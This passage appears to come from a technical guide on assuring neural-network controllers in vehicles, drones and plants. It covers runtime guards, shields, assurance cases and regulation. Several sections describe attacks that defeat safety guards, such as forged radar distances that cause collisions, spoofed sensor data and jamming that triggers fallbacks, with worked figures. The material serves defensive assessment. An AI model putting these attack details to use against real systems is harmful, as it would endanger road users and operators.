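| Shield | Picks an allowed action from a fixed list, here the four in the table above | −3 m/s² |
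| Barrier-function filter | Changes the command as little as possible | About −1.3 m/s² |

In Simplex, the trusted controller can do less than the controller it backs up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design, because a fallback that only stops a car is much easier to verify than one that drives it. Some fallbacks do more than stop the vehicle. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

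In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the arrangement on two real machines with neural-network controllers. One is a pole balanced on a rotating arm. Its guard combines the angles and speeds into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over at 1, and the network regains control only below 0.1, which keeps control from switching back and forth. When someone pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability and the fallback brought it back.

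This guard checks only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues note that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left the prediction out because computing time was tightly limited. The omission never caused a failure in their tests, probably because they had estimated the recoverable region cautiously. The guard also checks that the network's output is fresh, because the longest measured delay for a network command was 3.98 milliseconds and the pole needs a new command every 4 milliseconds.

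Their second machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor. Its guard limits the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and to 1 m/s when the obstacle is closer, and stops the rover when the obstacle is closer still. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. The rover began to weave and the guard slowed it several times, but the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. These were demonstrations on a 20 m course, so they don't give a failure rate.

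Such a guard is useful only if an attacker who takes over the network's computer can't also change the guard. Sha writes that engineers have to verify this protection, and also that the fallback runs on time and works correctly despite the assumed faults. On the rover, the guard and the network run in separate virtual machines on one board. Only the guard's machine can command the motors, and it has no internet connection. The assessor also has to examine the software that keeps the two machines apart.

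### Building shields and filters

A shield specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded controller keeps its original action whenever the shield allows it. To build a shield, developers first model the plant's behaviour as a finite number of states. Software then calculates the risk of each action in each state, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

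*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a grid world where an opponent tries to catch the agent. With a shield that allowed no risk of capture, the agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the opponent. An agent trained without a shield never learned to avoid the opponent. The shield was calculated on the assumption that the opponent behaves in certain ways, so the result does not cover an opponent that can behave differently.

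A shield needs a list of actions, whereas a barrier-function filter can choose any value. It enforces a barrier condition on whatever the network commands, so nobody has to prove that the network meets the condition by itself. For the cruise control, the margin h can be the actual gap minus the gap that full braking requires. For a controller that acts in steps, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, write the condition as

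h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

The filter finds the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies this condition. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the margin the machine may use up in one step. With γ close to 1, the filter intervenes only at the last moment, as in the example at 44 m. With γ = 0.2, the filter prevents the car from holding its speed at any gap below 56.7 m, so braking starts earlier.

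Sometimes no command satisfies the condition, for example if another car cuts in 20 m ahead. The filter's guarantee then no longer applies, so an assessor should ask what the filter does. Tan and colleagues' filter commands its drone to stop moving in that case.

### Safe-Sec-visor and secrecy

Some machines must also hide information from outside observers. The field's term for this is "opacity", which has nothing to do with whether people can understand a network. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues describe a drone that follows a series of targets while an outsider, who can measure its position to within 2 m, tries to work out whether it started in a secret area. Their guard, Safe-Sec-visor, extends an earlier design that covered only safety, from *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). *Sandboxing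 (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022) reports that researchers have applied the earlier design to physical equipment.

Every tenth of a second, Safe-Sec-visor does the following:

1. A safety monitor calculates where the network's command would take the drone. It rejects the command if the drone would leave the region in which the fallback can keep it safe.
2. A security monitor keeps track of an imaginary second drone that started outside the secret area. It looks for a command that would keep this drone so close to the real one that the observer could not tell them apart. If there is none, it rejects the network's command.
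3. If either monitor rejects the command, a fallback controller takes over for that step and steers both drones so that safety and secrecy hold.

The observer can therefore never rule out that the drone started at a non-secret location. The proof covers only the monitors, the fallback and the model of the drone, so nobody has to verify the network.

Zhong and colleagues simulated 300 starting positions for 60 seconds each. With the guard, every flight stayed within its position and speed limits and kept its starting area secret. Without it, every flight broke the limits and 28% revealed the starting area. But the guard accepted only 31% of the network's commands, so the drone was mostly controlled by the fallback, which only keeps it safe and its starting area secret. A network that respected the limits more often might keep control for longer. An assessor should ask for this acceptance rate,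 since a guard can achieve a perfect safety record by rejecting almost all of the controller's commands.

The guarantee also depends on the guard having the drone's true position and speed. The design keeps a secret from someone watching the drone, but it does not protect against an attacker who forges the drone's readings.

### When the guard gets the same false readings

If an attacker adds 10 m to every radar distance in the cruise-control car, the guard calculates with 41.7 m when the true gap is 31.7 m, and still accepts full braking as sufficient. If both cars then brake fully, they collide after 3.2 seconds with a speed difference of 10 m/s. A forged speed can do even more harm. If the radar shows the lead car travelling at 25 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the guard accepts a gap of only 22.9 m.

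The guard's code works as designed in both cases, so a proof about the code would not reveal the problem. The assessor has to feed the same forged readings to the network and the guard in a simulator and measure the true gap. Nesti and colleagues' rover has this weakness too, because its network and guard get their distances from the same laser scanner. Its guard ignores the camera, so an altered image cannot mislead it.

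Tan and colleagues fed false data to a barrier-function filter on a real drone that had to stay inside a 6 m square. They altered one position reading in four ways, first with an ordinary filter and then with a new one that cross-checks two sets of readings.

| Change to the reading | Ordinary filter | Cross-checking filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 m | Drone leaves the square | Drone returns and stays inside |
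| Random noise added | Stays inside | Stays inside |
| Multiplied by 0.25 | Leaves the square | Returns and stays inside |
| Shifted by 1.5 m | Leaves the square | Returns, but flies more cautiously on one side |

The new filter assumes that any one of the eight position and velocity readings may be false. It works out every position that would fit the recent readings if one of them were wrong, then chooses a command that is safe for all these positions. A reading stuck at 2.5 m contradicts the velocity readings as soon as the drone moves, so the filter can discard it. A reading shifted by a constant amount fits the velocities as well as the true one does, so the filter has to keep two possible positions, 1.5 m apart, inside the square. This would explain the cautious path.

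These results are encouraging but narrow. The attacker could falsify only one reading, and in the flight tests the second set was a copy of the first, not the output of separate sensors. Tan and colleagues do not describe the guarded controller as learned, although the filter would treat a network's commands the same way.

A second identical sensor may not help if one attack deceives both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies tend to share design faults and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this risk. If the guard combines its sensors by taking the smaller of a radar distance and a camera distance, an attacker who lengthens only one gains nothing, but one who shortens either can make the car brake. With three independent sensors, the guard can use the middle value, which a single forged reading cannot move outside the range of the other two.

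### Triggering the fallback on purpose

An attacker who wants to stop a service may not need to defeat the guard. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) calls one version of this semantic denial of service. It searches driving software for cases in which objects an attacker places near the road make the car stop or give up a manoeuvre when normal driving practice would let it continue. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), false laser-scanner data caused a real autonomous vehicle to make an emergency stop in one test and abandon its mission in another. The researchers class both outcomes as fail-safe because the vehicle stayed intact, but an attacker can still stop the operator's vehicle at will.

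The fallback can also be dangerous. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026) models cars that receive the state of traffic lights by radio, and an attacker who floods the receiver with junk messages. After half a second without a valid message, a car takes another second to hand over to its fallback. At 15 m/s, it travels 22.5 m in those 1.5 seconds. Under one fallback policy, the car then makes a controlled stop before the junction, which may block the road. Under the other, it drives on using its own sensors, which in this model cannot detect a red light, so it may cross on red.

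To test for this weakness, an assessor can forge one input at a time and record how often the guard intervenes, how long the machine stays out of service and what it takes to restart it. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the danger makes false stops harder to cause, but it delays every stop. If confirmation takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels another 6 m, which the designer has to add to the required gap. Slowing down in stages, as the rover does, limits the damage from a false alarm because the machine can keep working.

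### Guards that operators switch off

Designers can make a guard safer by assuming worse conditions. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a road that may be slippery. The designer assumes that the following car can brake at only 3 m/s², that the lead car can brake at 6 m/s², and that the following car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The following car would travel 9 m before its brakes respond and another 150 m before it stops, while the lead car would stop in 75 m, so the required gap is 84 m. The cruise control aims for 52 m, so the guard would brake constantly, even on a dry road. Many drivers would switch it off and have no protection on ice.

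*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measured this conflict for shields around a learned controller whose perception system sometimes reports the wrong position. Its simplest shield for uncertain perception uses past readings and average error rates to calculate how likely each position is. A more cautious one allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under every error rate that fits the test data. For example, if the chance that an action is safe lies between 54% and 87%, a cautious shield that requires 60% blocks it.

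The table shows results for the most harmful fixed pattern of perception errors that a search found within the estimated range. Each shield was set to minimise failures. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action.

| Simulated task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | Single estimate | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing | Whole range | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
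| Grid with obstacles | Single estimate | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Grid with obstacles | Whole range | 8% | 78% | 14% |

The more cautious shield prevents some failures, but fewer runs finish safely because many more get stuck. It still fails often in the taxiing task, where it requires each action to be safe with a probability of at least 95%. Over 20 steps, this guarantees only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the whole run is safe. The guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated range, and an attacker may be able to push them outside it.

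An assessor should also run the guard with no attack or fault and count how often it intervenes. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They justified the small zones by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack raised that speed to 2 m/s. Measuring actual conditions, such as the road's grip, lets a guard apply strict limits only when they are needed. Operators may still need a way to switch the guard off, in which case the machine should limit who can do so and record each time they do.

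### People as the guard

A person who supervises a controller also acts as a guard, but with a much longer delay. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a bad command and brake, a car at 30 m/s travels 45 m in that time, which raises the gap required in the braking example from 41.7 to 86.7 m. The driver also has to decide whether a surprising command is wrong. If the network suddenly brakes at 48 m, the driver may not have time to find out whether it detected something they missed.

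Human approval works better for slower processes. The operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant had several minutes to compare the network's recommendations with their own judgement. A remote worker for a robotaxi fleet has much less time and can make mistakes, as one did in January 2026 when answering a Waymo car's query about a school bus.

Remote supervision can also become overloaded, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. Ten workers who each take 20 seconds to answer a request can handle 1,800 requests an hour. If a power cut produces 2,400 requests in an hour, 600 are still waiting at the end, and the newest will wait another 20 minutes. During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was giving its cars more information about regional power cuts. This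 helps only if the cars then need fewer confirmations, which an assessor can test by simulating a blackout across the whole fleet.

Some cars have both a human and an automatic guard. According to NVIDIA, its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned network for the main driving task and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. The software is a level 2 system, so the driver must also supervise it. The assessor should test each guard without the other, because a driver who relies on the automatic one may stop paying attention.

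An assessor can measure what a human guard contributes by inserting wrong commands into a driving simulator without warning, including after an uneventful hour, and recording how many people catch and how long they take. If people are too slow, the machine can stop first and wait for a person's approval before continuing. After an emergency stop, Nesti and colleagues' rover returns control to the network only once an operator has acknowledged the event. The operator can look at the obstacle while the rover is standing still, without having to interpret the network's output.

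## Judging whether the evidence is enough

An assessor of the cruise-control car may have 3,000 simulations without a failure, a proof that covers five seconds, and a guard that brakes in time if the radar is accurate. It isn't obvious what these results show together. Engineers set out their reasoning in an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. For a rule-based controller, engineers can support part of the argument by citing a line of the program, but a network has no such line, so its case depends much more on tests, proofs and guards.

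### Claims, arguments and assumptions

A case has a top claim that rests on smaller claims, and the smallest of these rest directly on evidence. For the tank, one small claim is that the inlet valve closes whenever the tank is full. The evidence is the eight-row table, and the argument is that the table covers every combination of signals. This argument holds only if the level signal is correct. An attacker who inverts the signal makes the claim false, even though the table is still right.

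The top claim has to be narrow enough to test, unlike "the car is safe". According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the claim should identify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the machine and how much risk is acceptable.

Assumptions can be left unsupported when several teams divide the work. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) gives a template that splits a medical controller into a machine-learning part and a control algorithm that acts on its output. One argument shows that the algorithm is safe if the learned part's output is safe, and a separate argument has to justify the learned part. The split makes the work manageable, but the safety case is incomplete if nobody finishes the second argument. An assessor can look for such gaps by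 listing every assumption and checking which claim or measurement supports it.

Another way to test a case is to collect objections to it, called defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial cases, one for adaptive cruise control. One objection was that the case relied on a radar and machine-learning system whose internal workings nobody had analysed. The study rated this as reasonably specific about the flaw and its location but generic about why it mattered. An objection such as "the car brakes hard at 48 m, and the car behind may hit it" could be more useful to a developer.

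### A case that failed a targeted test

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building such cases in six stages, from defining the learned component's safety requirements to testing it in the complete system. The method produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a system that brakes for pedestrians.

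*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The developers test it first. A separate team then tests it under a plan the developers have not seen, which includes starting positions close to the obstacle.

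| Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Separate team, 500 random trials | Separate team, 250 trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | **23.5 on average** |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

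The random trials appeared to satisfy all three requirements, but the trials near the obstacle did not, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the training and test plans. An assessor could have objected before the trials near the obstacle, because a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63%. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission, and an average of 15.9 doesn't show how many missions exceeded it.

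The separate team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and ran a model checker on it, which gave a success rate of 60.4%. This does not independently confirm the simulation result, because the team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 more simulated trials, and an error in the simulator would affect both results. The formulas in the paper also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, one of them requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint, but assessors have to look for such errors in formal properties.

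### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it assumes | What makes it lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A cause of one behaviour, or a reason to test an input | An intervention has confirmed the cause | Retraining, or inputs unlike those examined |
| Attack tests | The existence of a harmful change, and a minimum estimate of the harm | Realistic limits on the attacker | Retraining, a better attack, or new access for the attacker |
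| Fault tests | The reaction to each fault tried | Real faults resemble the simulated ones in size, timing and combination | Retraining, wear, or new hardware or surrounding software |
| Scenario tests | An upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use | Independent, representative scenarios and an accurate simulator | Retraining, new operating conditions, or developers practising on the tests |
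| Network proofs | A limit on one command for every input in a set | A correct property, a sound verifier and matching arithmetic | Any change to the weights, or a different chip |
| Closed-loop proofs | Safe motion from stated starting states, for a stated or unlimited time | Correct plant equations, timing and limits on disturbances | Any change to the weights, plant or timing, or a disturbance beyond the limits |
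| Run-time guard | A limit on harm, whatever the network commands | True readings, a working fallback and protection from the attacker | A change to the sensors, brakes or plant, or somebody switching it off |

Several pieces of evidence together may be weaker than they look. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling them without checking whether they depend on each other or could fail for the same reason. Suppose scenario tests, fault tests and an attack search each have a 10% chance of missing a certain weakness. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if all three use the same simulator, and there is a 5% chance that it can't reproduce the weakness, the chance that they all miss it is about 5%.

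### A short case for the cruise control

Suppose the developer makes this top claim: "On a dry motorway at up to 30 m/s, the car with this network and the braking guard will not hit the car ahead, even if an attacker adds up to 10 m to the radar distance." The guard, described in the previous section, assumes that both cars can brake at 6 m/s².

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
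| Without interference, the car keeps its safe distance while the lead car brakes at 2 m/s² | Closed-loop proof | Supported for five seconds from the benchmark's starting states |
| In ordinary traffic, it fails to keep that distance in fewer than 0.1% of runs | 3,000 random simulations without a failure | Supported with 95% confidence if the simulator is accurate |
| The guard brakes in time, whatever the network commands | Calculation of the required gap and tests of the brakes | Supported if the guard's readings are true |
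| The guard still brakes in time if the distance reads 10 m too high | None | **False** |
| An attacker cannot add more than 10 m or falsify the relative speed | None | **Unsupported** |
| The car runs the network and guard that the assessor examined | Digital signatures checked at start-up | Supported if the attacker cannot replace the check |

The developer can repair the false claim by making the guard subtract 10 m from every distance reading. With the car at 30 m/s and the lead car at 20 m/s, the guard then requires a reading of 51.7 m instead of 41.7 m. If both cars are at 30 m/s, holding speed requires a reading of only 13 m. The cruise control aims for 52 m, so the stricter guard would seldom interfere in steady traffic.

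This repair doesn't help with the unsupported claim. An attacker who can write messages to the guard may be able to add 50 m as easily as 10 m, or make the lead car appear faster than it is. Message authentication can stop forged messages but not a false radar echo, so the guard also needs a different type of sensor. Until the developer adds and tests both, the evidence supports only a much weaker top claim, limited to when nobody is tampering with the radar.

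More clean simulations wouldn't close this gap. They would lower the estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic, but that claim already has support.

### Refusing, restricting or accepting the controller

An assessor should refuse to let a learned controller run the machine if any of these is true:

- Nobody can state precisely enough to test what the controller must never do.
- A wrong command can cause unacceptable harm before a guard or a person can intervene, and no closed-loop proof rules this out.
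- One attack can falsify both the network's readings and the guard's.
- The operator cannot run the plant, or stop it safely, without the network.
- The supplier can change the network without telling the operator.

Some of these controllers can still give advice on slow processes, where a person has enough time and independent information to judge each recommendation, as at the Yokkaichi plant. A cruise control that makes ten decisions a second is too fast for this. The assessor also has to check that operators do judge the advice, for example by inserting wrong recommendations without warning. Even if operators catch all of 20, they could miss up to about 14% of wrong recommendations in general. If they accept almost everything, the network is in control in practice, and the assessor should judge it as a controller.

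To accept a controller behind a guard, the assessor needs a separate case showing that an attacker can't reach the guard through the network, that the fallback can recover the machine from every state the guard allows, and that the operator can tolerate the false stops. A guard also covers only the harm its rule describes, so the assessor needs other evidence for every other harm. For example, the braking guard prevents the car from hitting the one ahead, but it would let the network brake suddenly at 48 m and cause a collision from behind.

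Without a guard, the closed-loop proof has to cover the whole operating range and everything the attacker can change. This is currently realistic only for small controllers with a few measured inputs.

After an update, the last column of the evidence table shows what to repeat. New weights invalidate the tests and proofs of the old network, but the evidence for the guard remains valid unless the guard depended on a property of that network, such as its top speed. If the brakes are replaced, proofs about single commands still hold, but the closed-loop proof and the guard's calculations need redoing. The operator should keep the previous version ready to restore until the assessor has finished.

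Evidence can also become insufficient when the network hasn't been updated. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using run-time monitors to stop relying on a learned component once the evidence for its competence is no longer sufficient. Suppose the tests predicted an average of one guard intervention per 1,000 km, and the car has ten in its first 1,000 km. If the prediction were right and the interventions were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million. The operator should stop the network from controlling the car and investigate, even if nobody has been hurt.

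### What authorities ask for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, issued guidance concluding that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, partly because it can invent plausible but false information. They didn't rule out other learned controllers, but they advised operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need.

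If an operator does use AI, the agencies recommend limiting its active control unless a person is involved. They also ask operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, but they leave the numbers to the operators. They encourage operators to use explanation tools but call it an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial plants. The guidance therefore gives little support to a safety claim based on an explanation alone. Compliance is voluntary. The agencies also note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing.

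The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the amount of evidence to match a system's risk and how much people rely on it. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether testing covered abnormal conditions, and whether the human role is realistic. It says simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

These European rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March, and the agency had not yet published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A later proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) sought comments on draft guidance that includes reinforcement learning and operation without a person present.

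The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also considers existing methods insufficient. Conventional certification traces each line of code back to a requirement, but the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of machine learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency's roadmap distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, and that the latter may need recurrent certification.

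ED-324, an international industry standard for aircraft, is still in development. EUROCAE, the European standards body working on it, aims to publish an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

For road vehicles, Imrie and colleagues note that functional-safety standards have traditionally not addressed the special features of machine learning. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can act later through inquiries and recalls, as it did with Waymo's cars. States can also restrict where driverless cars operate, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. Much of the evidence regulators act on therefore comes from failures on public roads.

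Nuclear regulators are more restrictive. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation for mission-critical engineering, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 review of gaps in its rules, expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. It also reports that the main concern about shared failures in digital nuclear controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, so two copies of one network would not count as independent protection.

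The EU's AI Act covers several sectors, and its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Aircraft follow a separate route, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements.

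### Whether to wait for verification

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect that people will have fewer chances to intervene as AI replaces human labour, and that changing course will become prohibitively expensive. They want safeguards now, while there is enough investment to pay for them, but without society losing the benefits of AI.

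Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says that company boards and investors push for adoption, which squeezes the time for testing. Lee, who runs a company that sells industrial security, also warns that an AI supplier could disappear in a market downturn, so operators need to be able to run their plants without it.

A stricter position is to keep learned systems out of critical functions until somebody can verify them. Two sources come close to this. The US nuclear review expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles, and CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions.

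Supporters of guarded deployment answer that existing alternatives also fail. Written rules led to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, and a remote worker's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus. EASA says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. If a learned controller would prevent fatal accidents, waiting to use it until somebody can verify it fully also leads to deaths.

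Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) take a middle position in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They argue that AI should have limited autonomy in critical infrastructure, because systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty handle crises and cascading failures badly.

Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh rare attacks against everyday accidents. Suppose a fleet has ten serious accidents a year with its present controllers and would have four with learned ones behind guards, but the learned controllers share a weakness that would let an attacker cause 1,000 accidents at once. One such attack every 500 years would add an average of two accidents a year, for a total of six, so the learned controllers would still be safer. One every 50 years would add 20, for a total of 24, making them much worse. Ordinary driving records aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer. Identical rule-based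 controllers can share weaknesses too, so a fair comparison has to include attacks on both.

People who want to wait for verification also need to say what must be verified. For a small controller with named inputs, this could be a closed-loop proof that engineers can complete with existing tools. For a car that steers by camera, nobody can specify exactly which images contain a pedestrian, so a complete proof may never be possible.

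The argument for guarded deployment is strongest for slow processes with independent protection, as at the Yokkaichi plant. It is weaker for a car that steers by camera, because a guard that has to recognise pedestrians may also need a learned vision network. If it does, the assessor has to make the same kind of case for the guard as for the controller.
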